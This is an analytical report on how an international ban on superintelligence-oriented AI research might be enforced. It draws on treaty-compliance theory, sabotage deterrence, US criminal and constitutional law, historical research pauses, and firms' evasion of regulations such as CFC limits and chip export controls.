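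Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as the amount of change it requires, and use a model of trade to show why deeper treaties need larger penalties. Two countries each start with a tariff of 100 percent and agree to reduce it. If one cheats, the other suspends the agreement for a fixed number of periods. As the agreed cut gets larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With their figures, a threat to suspend the agreement for two periods is enough to protect a tariff cut of 5 percent, but even a threat to suspend it forever cannot protect a cut of more than about 37 percent.

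Downs and colleagues find a similar pattern in real treaties. The SALT II agreement allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent, so neither side gave up much. When governments made deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made it much harder for a violator to block penalties. The INF and START treaties required deep cuts and had no formal penalties, which seems to contradict the theory. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet Union was changing so much at the time that nobody knows how many missiles it would have kept without the treaties.

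A research ban would require a large change in behavior from any government that wants advanced AI and believes it can control it. By the reasoning of Downs and colleagues, the ban would therefore need a heavy penalty, and high compliance with ordinary treaties is little evidence that governments would comply with it. But they acknowledge that their argument fails if few important treaties involve a real temptation to cheat. If governments came to see superintelligence as a threat to themselves, as defenders of a ban hope, they would gain little from secret research. Disputes under the ban would then mostly concern unclear rules and weak enforcement at home, problems that Chayes and Chayes think consultation and technical help can solve.

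### Whether distrust spreads

According to Brewster, Guzman regards reputation as a major reason, perhaps the main one, states obey international law. Reputation encourages compliance most if a government that breaks one promise loses trust everywhere. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, think this usually does not happen. They compare a state to a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer and then botches a website. A new neighbour might decide that he is unreliable in general, but someone who has employed him for years would still trust him to look after the house, though not to teach programming.

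In this theory, a breach should reduce trust in another agreement only if the same pressures affect both agreements and the violator values the second no more than the first. A state that breaks an important treaty gives others reason to expect that it would abandon lesser promises under the same pressure, but breaking a treaty it barely cares about does not show that it would break an important one.

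Other states would therefore distrust a government caught doing banned AI research mainly in agreements about AI, where it would face the same temptation. They would doubt its promises to limit training runs or military AI, but would have little reason to expect it to default on a loan. Downs and Jones found hardly any examples in the literature of a breach in one field, such as the environment, damaging a state's reputation in all others. The critics' warning that a broken ban would spoil the next agreement is most plausible if that agreement is also about AI, which is the kind that people worried about superintelligence would most need.

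Other states can retaliate in an unrelated field, for example by restricting trade. Downs and Jones call this a linkage penalty and distinguish it from a loss of reputation. A linkage penalty is applied where it hurts the violator most, whereas states that merely distrusted the violator would protect themselves where its next breach would hurt them most. A linkage penalty can be severe, but somebody has to organise it and bear some of the resulting harm.

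Exclusion from future treaties may also seem minor to a state when its national security is at stake. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion*, an article in the *Washington University Global Studies Law Review*, argues that other states may also treat violations as signs of a security threat. Chayes and Chayes make a similar point about the ABM Treaty. Without the treaty, the United States would have responded to a Soviet missile defence with a suitable military or political move, but the same defence built in breach of the treaty would have brought "a hostile reaction across the board".

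The one clear breach of the ABM Treaty brought a milder reaction. The treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and facing inland, and claimed it was for tracking objects in space. The United States complained for years and said progress on other arms agreements depended on a solution, but it never seriously considered leaving the treaty. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. Chayes and Chayes think the United States could be patient because the radar did not threaten the treaty's basic bargain. The radar was also so large that satellites could photograph it throughout the dispute.

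### What 224 studies found

In 2022 Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of the statistical evidence on whether treaties work. They collected 224 studies and combined the results of the 82 that met a higher standard of quality. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their drafters intended. The researchers found no measurable benefit overall from treaties on human rights, the environment, humanitarian matters, shipping and security.

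Poirier and Hoffman write in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only feature of treaty design that showed promise in the review. By enforcement they mean penalties such as fines or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency had no clear association with better results. Treaties also seemed to do worse when more countries took part in the negotiations, possibly because each compromise weakened the text.

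The studies found larger effects when they measured change from the date of signing than from ratification or the date a treaty became law. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that treaties may work partly through socialisation, in which officials who negotiate and sign a rule come to accept it as normal. This would help an unverified ban, because socialisation doesn't depend on inspections. But the timing is indirect evidence. A government may sign because it has already decided to change its policy, and the improvement would then begin around the same date even if the treaty didn't cause it.

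The findings apply only partly to a research ban. The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out SALT, INF and New START, the agreements in which Washington and Moscow watched each other most closely. Arms treaties are also few and differ widely, which makes them hard to study statistically. Poirier and Hoffman say that some of the treaties without measurable effects may lack good studies.

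The finding on oversight should not count heavily against arms inspectors either. Many human rights treaties rely on a committee that reads governments' reports on themselves, whereas arms inspectors can count missiles directly. The success of trade treaties may be more instructive. Exporters notice a new tariff quickly, and their government can retaliate with a tariff that it can later remove. A breach of a research ban might go unnoticed for years, and neither side could undo what the violator had learned.

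### After detection

In *After Detection – What?* (1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that negotiators spent too much effort on detecting violations and too little on what would follow. A potential violator cares about detection mainly because of the response, and a government may find many reasons not to respond. The evidence may be incomplete, its allies may disagree, and its voters may not want to pay for a new arms race.

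Governments between the world wars often failed this test. In March 1935 Germany openly broke the military limits of the Treaty of Versailles. Three months later Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a navy 35 percent as large as its own. Downs and colleagues cite research showing that the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the naval limits agreed in Washington in 1922, and that domestic politics prevented a firm response to those it knew about. The United States also broke the limits with its aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which each displaced nearly 36,000 tons when the maximum was 33,000.

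If one state violated a research ban, the simplest response would be for the other side to resume research. Downs and Jones explain why a threat to resume it permanently is hard to believe. The violator can later point out that both sides are suffering from the competition and propose restoring the agreement. The other side would benefit from accepting, and the violator could foresee this before it cheated. The threat is even harder to believe from a government that fears superintelligence, because it would be threatening to do what it considers most dangerous.

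Other forms of retaliation avoid this difficulty. Under the MIRI draft, members would respond to violations with international pressure, such as sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt the development of superintelligence if necessary. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could suppress projects in other countries. It is much less clear who would punish the United States or China. Each could veto decisions under the draft, and many of their allies depend on them for trade or protection.

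### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence that needs no treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that if one state tries to dominate the others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals would begin by spying and could go on to interfere covertly with a training run, launch cyberattacks on the power supply and finally attack data centres physically. The three believe that the great powers are already in this position, and they want governments to make the threat clearer and more stable.

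The threat of attack is most credible against large data centres, which are expensive, easy to find and slow to replace, so it could support a limit on computing power. It is a poor way to prevent banned research, because a team with eight chips has little to attack, and its members would keep their knowledge if its computers were destroyed. The threat might also encourage governments to move sensitive work to small hidden sites. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and historians who have studied the Iraqi side argue that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start a larger and more secret weapons programme.

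A state might also attack a project that does not exist. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its rival has a secret project. Its intelligence service would report a project 90 percent of the time if there was one, and 10 percent of the time if there was not. If the service reports a project, the chance that it is real is only 50 percent.

Whether the government then attacks depends on what it fears. Let *H* be the harm an attack would prevent if the project is real, and *F* the harm it would cause if the project is not. Attacking seems worthwhile when the chance that the project exists is above *F* / (*F* + *H*):

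| Harm prevented if real (*H*) | Harm caused if false (*F*) | Confidence needed to attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 33% |
| 45 | 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 100 | 91% |

With the numbers in the first row, the government would attack based on the report above, and half of such attacks would hit innocent targets. The government in the second row is much more afraid of superintelligence and would attack on slight suspicion, so the fear that makes states willing to keep a ban can also make the ban more dangerous. In the third row, the rival has nuclear weapons and might use them in reply, so the government would need to be almost certain before attacking. An unverified ban would rarely allow that certainty, and the rival knows it. Between the United States and China, covert cyber sabotage is therefore a more believable threat than a missile strike, because it is less likely to start a war.

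Governments have attacked on doubtful evidence before. In August 1998 American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. American officials said a soil sample from the site contained a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX, but they never proved that the factory had made any. The attack deprived Sudan of much of its supply of medicines. Sanctions based on a false accusation also do harm, but governments can lift them once they discover the mistake.

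### Criminal law and the chance of getting caught

States can respond to a suspected breach by another state only with the blunt tools above, but they can use police, courts and prisons against their own scientists and companies. In the cheating game, doubling the penalty deters as much as doubling the chance of exposure, though studies of ordinary crime suggest that people do not behave this way. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin found much better evidence that the likelihood of getting caught deters crime than that longer sentences do.

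One reason is that people care less about the distant future. Suppose somebody gives each year in prison 20 percent less weight than the year before. A sentence of 20 years then seems only about 11 percent worse than a sentence of 10 years, while doubling the chance of getting caught doubles the expected punishment. Many offenders also do not know what sentence they face, or assume they will escape it. Scientists have a further reason to care more about conviction than about the length of the sentence, since any conviction would probably end their careers.

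Most of this evidence concerns offences such as theft and drunk driving, and AI researchers may weigh the risks more carefully than those offenders do. But it suggests that a law with moderate penalties and active investigators would prevent more banned research than one with harsh penalties that nobody enforces. Harsh penalties can also make witnesses reluctant to report a colleague and juries reluctant to convict.

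The law would first need a definition that tells researchers in advance what they may not do. American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for an ordinary person to understand, and they might strike down one that banned "research that advances AI towards superintelligence". Courts can also read a broad law narrowly. Congress copied the broad definition in the Chemical Weapons Convention into American law, and prosecutors used it against a woman who had put irritating chemicals on a rival's door handle and letterbox. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover such a local crime. A narrow definition also has a drawback, because a detailed list of what is forbidden implies that everything else is permitted, as Chayes and Chayes note of treaties in general.

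Prosecutors would also have to show what the accused knew or intended, since an honest researcher may discover a dangerous method by accident. The law would have to apply to company directors as well as junior staff, or firms could let employees bear the legal risk. Other countries would need similar laws, because a researcher could move to a country without one, and most countries extradite people only for acts that are crimes in both places.

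In the United States, the government would need a new law from Congress before it could ban AI research. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) explains that the Supreme Court expects Congress to explicitly authorise decisions of major economic or political importance, so an agency could not base a ban on a vague older law. The paper also warns that the normal rulemaking process may be too slow for AI, because definitions would need frequent revision. Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Aaron Scher at MIRI, so both have reason to look for ways in which restrictions could be lawful.

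### American limits on banning publication

A treaty cannot override the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that an international agreement could free the government from constitutional limits. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect academic AI research, and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly.

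One plan would classify AI research, so that scientists could publish it only after the government declassified it. Lawyers call an order that stops speech before it happens a prior restraint, and American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. To defend one, the government must show that publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. This standard goes back to the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

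The government would find it hard to show that a paper on a cheaper way to train language models meets that standard. Any disaster the paper contributed to might come years later and only in combination with many other papers, so the threat would not be immediate. The government would also have to persuade a judge that AI might escape human control, which experts still dispute. It had an easier case in 1979, when a federal judge temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Even then, the government dropped the case after about six months because similar information had appeared elsewhere.

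Mark and Scher nevertheless see the Atomic Energy Act as a reasonable model for classifying AI research. The comparison is limited because the state ran nuclear weapons research from the start of the Manhattan Project, while private companies do most frontier AI research. Hardly anyone needed bomb designs for other work, but thousands of ordinary products use the same methods as frontier AI research.

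Restrictions on training and releasing models are more likely to survive a court challenge. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, the numbers that training produces. Even if it did protect weights, they expect courts to accept a licensing system with clear procedures, similar to the approval of new drugs or aircraft. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Constitution protects conducting scientific experiments, as distinct from publishing their results. The government can also refuse to fund research without forbidding anyone to write about it.

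An American research ban would therefore probably be stronger against experiments and the release of models than against the publication of ideas. A professor might lawfully describe a new training method that nobody in the country could lawfully test, and a secret laboratory abroad could try it. This gap would matter less at large AI companies, which already keep many of their best methods secret for commercial reasons.

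## How scientists have responded to bans and pauses on research

Even if the courts allow a research ban, it works only if researchers change what they do. Since 1939 scientists have faced several limits on their work, nearly all of them without inspectors. Some scientists obeyed and gave up the work. Others moved it to another place, funder or field (displacement). In many cases the work was eventually finished, but later than it would have been (delay).

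The same restriction can have all three effects. Suppose a country restricts 100 equal projects for four years. Fifty stop, 40 move abroad and continue at three quarters of their former speed, and ten continue at home at full speed despite the restriction. Anyone who counts projects at home will see a 90 percent drop. But the field as a whole still progresses at 40 percent of its former speed (40 × 0.75 + 10), so after four years it is only 2.4 years behind.

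| Case | Who set the limit | What it covered | Who checked | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission, 1939–40 | Physicists, then journal editors | Publication | Editors, from 1940 | Research continued in secret |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Biologists | Certain experiments | Nobody | Stopped for about seven months |
| Bird flu, 2012–13 | Flu researchers | Making the virus spread between mammals | Nobody | Stopped for a year |
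| Flu and coronaviruses, 2014–17 | White House | Federal money | Funding agency | Partly stopped, then resumed |
| Embryonic stem cells, 2001–09 | President Bush | Federal money for new cell lines | Funding agency | Slowed, and partly moved |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Chinese health authorities | Pregnancies from edited embryos | Hospital ethics committees, on paper | One scientist broke the rules |
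| Cryptography, until 2000 | US government | Exports | Licensing officials and prosecutors | Spread abroad |
| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Biologists, later the White House | Creating a living cell | Nobody, then funding agencies | Work on components continues |

### Pauses that scientists chose

In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard saw that a splitting uranium atom might release enough neutrons to split others, which could make a bomb possible. He asked colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to keep their measurements from Germany. The plan could work only if they all agreed, because anyone could read a published result. Most were willing, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris refused and published his measurements in March and April. Within days of the April paper, German physicists wrote to their government about uranium's military uses.

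Secrecy worked better from 1940, when American journals agreed to let a committee review papers on fission before publication. The committee held back the sensitive ones until after the war. Secrecy may have slowed the German programme. Enrico Fermi's group in New York had found that pure graphite was suitable for a reactor, and Szilard persuaded him not to publish. A German team then tested impure graphite and got a discouraging result, and the German programme relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much withholding Fermi's result mattered.

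In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals no longer carried papers on fission. He concluded from this that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

The physicists had limited only publication, but in July 1974 eleven American biologists, including Paul Berg, asked their colleagues to stop some experiments. Recombinant DNA, the joining of genes from different organisms, had just become practical. The biologists feared that someone might accidentally give a common gut bacterium a toxin, resistance to antibiotics or genes from a tumour virus. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules. No civilian laboratory is known to have broken the pause, but nobody checked, and the secret Soviet weapons programme was starting to use genetic engineering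 in the same years.

The Asilomar guidelines shaped the rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide, according to ORF Middle East. The NIH rules had some force from 1976 because the agency could withdraw a laboratory's funding. In 1978 Harvard researchers who wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria took their experiment to Porton Down, a British military laboratory, because the rules required stricter containment than they had at home. Their rivals at Genentech, a new company, succeeded first. They needed much less containment because they built the gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells.

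Flu researchers copied the idea of a pause in January 2012. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. After a public outcry, 39 scientists announced that they would suspend such work for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year and ended it in January 2013, although researchers with American funding had to wait for new federal rules. The pause delayed new experiments, but the two teams published their earlier results while it was in effect.

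### Limits on public money

In October 2014 the White House stopped federal funding for experiments that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous, and asked privately funded scientists to stop voluntarily. The pause initially halted 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten of them. The pause ended in December 2017, but Fouchier and Kawaoka did not receive approval to resume until around the start of 2019, so their work was delayed by more than four years.

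Officials mostly had to rely on what researchers told them. In 2016 the NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, a New York organisation that funded coronavirus research in Wuhan, whether its plans fell under the pause. The NIH then let the work proceed on condition that EcoHealth report any altered virus that grew much faster than the original. In 2021 the NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed.

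The US government adopted a much broader policy in July 2026. It ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a biological agent more harmful in any of seven ways. Wain-Hobson, a critic of such work, notes with approval in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that this covers experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka. Institutions must review all their life-science projects and certify that they comply. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*.

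The ban is planned to start in mid-November 2026 and does not yet cover privately funded work, though officials will explore ways to include it, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the broad definitions would hinder the response to future outbreaks. About half of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, a slow-spreading and treatable disease, and they remain suspended, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Even Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter control of such research, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict.

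### What happened to stem-cell research

The best measurements of the effects of a funding limit come from research on human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. Researchers obtained them by destroying embryos, which many people consider wrong. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for the first time, but only for work on cell lines that already existed. In practice that meant 21 lines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*. Private donors, companies and state governments could still fund any embryonic stem cell research.

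Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the policy's effect by counting citations. They took 16 important stem-cell papers from before the policy and counted the later papers that cited each one every year, as a measure of the research that built on them. They compared the American share of this research with the foreign share, because the whole field was growing and other countries were catching up in many sciences. They then did the same for RNA interference, a way to switch off genes, because that field also took off in 1998 but faced no new restriction. If American work fell behind in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the policy was the likely reason.

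| Period | American stem-cell research, compared with the expected level |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% lower |
| 2002–2003 | 59% lower |
| 2004–2007 | 29% lower |

By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. If all seven years count equally, the shortfall adds up to about 2.9 years of expected American work. But the figures probably exaggerate the loss to science, because an American project that moved abroad was counted twice, lowering the American count and raising the foreign one.

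The recovery came mainly from researchers who had alternatives. The 25 leading American universities lost about 33 percent on average and recovered almost completely, while other institutions lost 46 percent. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, but it had to keep this work physically separate from anything federally funded. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign partners fell only in 2001. State governments also promised money, but little had arrived when the recovery began.

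*Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune*, an article in The Scientist, argued that the limits had increased total funding by mobilising states, industry and charities. The evidence does not support the same claim about research output, at least for the first three years. Some scientists probably also switched to animal or adult stem cells, which the policy did not restrict, so Furman and colleagues rejected those fields as their main comparison.

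The method also misses completely new lines of research that do not cite the old papers, and it cannot separate the effects of the policy from those of the uncertainty around it. Papers take six months to a year to appear, so a decision in August 2001 can hardly explain that year's drop. Scientists seem to have held back as soon as the 2000 election put federal funding in doubt.

Furman and colleagues expect scientists to work around a limit most often when the field is exciting, other money is available and researchers disagree with the reason for the limit. A treaty that bound every country would at least block scientists from working around a ban through foreign partners, and a law that covered private money would block them from using private funding, as Harvard did.

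### Limits backed by the law

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines prohibited such pregnancies, but the penalties were weak, and he had used forged ethics documents. Several American scientists had known of his plans or the pregnancy for months. Some tried to dissuade him, but none told the public. The work became public when a journalist found his entry in a trial registry, just before a conference where he meant to present it.

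He Jiankui had expected fame, but scientists around the world condemned him, his university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. China then made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos too, but he did not go ahead after Russian health officials called it premature. He Jiankui's experiment produced a third child in 2019, and no scientist has credibly reported another birth from an edited embryo since.

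This is good evidence that punishment and disgrace deter scientists who want recognition, but much weaker evidence about people content to work in secret. An edited baby also has little commercial value so far, although the American start-up Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to study embryo editing.

American limits on cryptography lasted longer and achieved less. The government treated strong encryption as a weapon, so exporting it required a licence. Americans could study and use it at home, but publishing research was risky because foreigners might read the results. In the early 1980s some researchers voluntarily sent their papers before publication to the National Security Agency, which objected to only a few.

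Government secrecy had already proved a short-lived advantage. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way for strangers to exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. GCHQ kept it secret, but three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same method in 1977 and published it.

Encryption software spread despite export rules. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free program called PGP, which soon reached other countries through the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but brought no charges. Because the export rules did not apply to printed books, his supporters later published the code on paper, shipped it to Europe and scanned it back into computers. A 1999 George Washington University survey found 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries.

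Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in California, challenged US export controls on encryption in court after officials told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that computer source code was speech, and two of the three judges on an appeal panel agreed in 1999. The appeal court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000. By then, foreign competition and the needs of online trade had also made the controls hard to defend. The controls did delay the wide use of strong encryption abroad, because large companies sold foreign customers products with weaker encryption for years.

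The comparison with AI is imperfect because the cryptography controls were one country's attempt to keep a technology from everyone else, while a treaty ban would be mutual. But an AI algorithm short enough to print in a book is as hard to contain as a cryptographic one was.

### Mirror bacteria

The most recent pause concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has created. Many biological molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth uses almost only one form of each. Biologists could in principle build a bacterium entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 researchers from ten countries warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape immune systems and natural predators, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). They recommended that nobody create the bacteria without compelling evidence that they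 would be safe, as Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts* reported.

Several of these researchers gave up their own ambitions. Kate Adamala, the lead author, had been one of four principal investigators on an American grant for research on mirror cells, according to a May 2026 opinion article in Mint, *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*. ECOticias reports that two charitable funders, Renaissance Philanthropy and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have ruled out paying for attempts to create mirror organisms. A UNESCO ethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. Britain's main public research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research open to misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

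The American policy of July 2026 explicitly bans federal funding for research on mirror organisms, as Clemson University explains to its researchers. But Huxiu reported in September that no government had yet outlawed the research. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders as a step towards stronger government action.

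Mint says that the moratorium has held so far. That is true as far as anyone knows, but it has hardly been tested. The 38 researchers thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so even somebody who ignored them could not have made one by now. Research on mirror molecules continues because they may lead to longer-lasting drugs. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus. Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which summarizes a RAND study, notes that some laboratories have named a mirror cell as their goal.

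Scientists also disagree about where research should stop. At the National Academies workshop in September 2025, the biochemist Andrew Ellington suggested the mirror ribosome, which a mirror cell would use to make its proteins, as a possible red line. Others pointed to large technical hurdles between a ribosome and a living cell. Ting Zhu, who works on mirror molecules in Hangzhou, told Chemistry World that he supported a cautious approach but did not expect anyone to make a complete mirror bacterium in the foreseeable future. A line drawn early in the research is safer and easier to recognise, but it also forbids more of the useful work.

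### Which conditions hold for AI

The pauses of 1974 and 2012 succeeded in small fields, where most of the people who could do the experiments knew each other. A researcher who ignored the pause could hardly have published the results without revealing the violation. The most advanced AI work is concentrated in a few companies, but thousands of researchers have the relevant skills and could test many new methods on a handful of chips. The companies also publish much less than biologists do, so a lack of publications would not show whether a company had stopped the research.

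Biologists also depended heavily on one funder, the NIH, which could enforce its guidelines by threatening to withdraw grants. The threat was weaker in the stem-cell case, where scientists could replace that money. AI companies pay for most frontier research themselves, so cutting off university grants would barely affect them. The nearest equivalent in AI to the NIH's power over grants is control over large numbers of chips, which small experiments do not need.

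Agreement about the danger of AI is harder to judge. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI better than humans at all tasks would have an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including AI researchers, signed a call for a ban on superintelligence. Concern is widespread, but agreement on stopping is not, and AI development did not slow down after thousands of people called for a six-month pause in March 2023. Most of the people who signed that call did not run the leading laboratories, whereas Berg and Adamala were stopping work that they or their colleagues wanted to do.

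The two pauses that scientists fully observed were also short, lasting seven months and a year, and the participants expected to resume work under safety rules. A young researcher can wait that long, but the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues have in mind would end the career he trained for. Scientists have accepted an indefinite limit only on mirror life, which no one can yet make.

Mint similarly lists five conditions for the mirror-life pause: agreement that the harm could not be contained, no commercial investment, a small community, no state that wanted to create mirror life first, and pioneers willing to abandon their own work. It argues that all five were necessary and that AI meets none of them. The claim that all five were necessary is too strong. Biologists in 1974 did not agree on how great the danger was, and American physicists in 1940 kept their results secret because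 they feared that a hostile state would get the bomb first, though they continued their research. The claim about AI is mostly right, and competition between states may be the hardest condition to change without a treaty.

### The objection about money

A sceptic can object that these scientists gave up very little money. In 1974 no company sold products made with recombinant DNA, and nobody has made money from mirror bacteria. The flu researchers risked losing grants and credit for publishing first, which matter a great deal to scientists, but the money at stake was far less than investors have put into AI.

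Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who signed the 1974 letter calling for a pause on some recombinant-DNA experiments, stood to profit from the research. In November 1974, during the pause, Stanford University applied for a patent on their method of joining genes. Licences eventually earned about $255 million, and Boyer helped to found Genentech in 1976. The pause cost them almost nothing because it covered only some experiments, ended within months, and left the patent just as valuable. A long ban on AI research, by contrast, would destroy much of the value of what AI researchers own and know.

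Cryptography is the only one of these cases in which large companies had established products to protect. For years, firms such as Microsoft and Netscape mostly obeyed the export rules and sold weaker versions of their products abroad. They also lobbied against the rules until the government relented, and some of their competitors moved development to countries without such controls.

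## How companies respond to limits on AI development

Software companies responded to the encryption rules by obeying, redesigning their products, lobbying or moving abroad. A company can also break a rule in secret. AI companies under a research ban would have the same five choices.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) uses the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between avoiding a law and trying to change it. A company avoids a law by reducing the burden the law places on it, either by making violations harder to detect or by finding a legal way to achieve the same result. The designers of file-sharing programs such as Napster tried this with copyright law. A company can also try to change the law, usually by lobbying.

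| Response | When it pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obey | The restricted work earns little, or the authorities can easily watch the company | DuPont gave up ozone-destroying gases |
| Redesign | The rule sets a number, and a product just below it still sells | Nvidia's chips for China |
| Lobby | The rule would cost more than the campaign | Campaign funds against state AI laws |
| Move | Another country allows the work | Chinese companies training models in Malaysia |
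| Hide | The gain is greater than the expected penalty | Chinese foam makers |

Suppose a rule would cost a company $10 billion. A redesigned product that avoids 80 percent of this cost is worth $8 billion, less the cost of developing it. A $100 million lobbying campaign pays for itself if it makes the rule more than one percentage point less likely. Hiding noncompliance is profitable unless the expected penalty is above $10 billion, so if the chance of exposure is 20 percent, the penalty has to be above $50 billion to deter it.

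### Gases that damage the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply. It had opposed limits for more than a decade, and around 1981 it stopped most of its work on substitutes because new regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it began to support an international limit, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

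American CFC producers supported a treaty partly because of scientific evidence of ozone loss. They also feared that, without one, Congress would restrict only them and leave the market to their European competitors. DuPont could afford to comply, since CFCs brought in about $600 million a year, roughly 2 percent of its sales, and it could hope to sell the substitutes at a higher price.

Some smaller businesses cheated, and the best-documented case concerns CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Under the protocol, all countries were to stop producing it by 2010. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, after 2012. Air samples had shown that the gas was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. The Environmental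 Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then approached Chinese foam companies, and 18 of them, in ten provinces, confirmed that they used CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measuring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes of the annual increase to eastern China.

The Chinese government inspected foam makers, closed illegal plants and prosecuted offenders. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to their 2008–2012 level. The cheating had gone on for roughly five years before scientists published the evidence, but it largely stopped within two years after that.

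Finding the CFC-11 breach in China did not require foreign inspectors, which is encouraging for an unverified ban. But CFC-11 can be detected because it escapes into the air, and a new training method leaves no such trace. The Chinese government also had little reason to protect a few foam makers, and would have much more reason to protect a company whose secret research gave China an advantage.

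### Chips that fit the export rules

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded both a limit on processing speed and a limit on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. About a month later Nvidia offered the A800, which calculated as fast as its A100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. It then made the H800 on the same principle, and DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model.

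A year later officials dropped data exchange from the test, so processing speed alone could bring a chip under the rule. Nvidia designed the H20, which had about 15 percent of the H100's processing speed but faster memory, which made it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied President Trump, who allowed the sales again in July.

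Any numerical limit on AI development gives companies an incentive to design around it. Yew and Judge mention a suggestion that companies might use decentralised training, which spreads the work over many machines, to get around limits on compute. A ban defined by purpose would be harder to design around, but researchers would also find it harder to know what it forbids.

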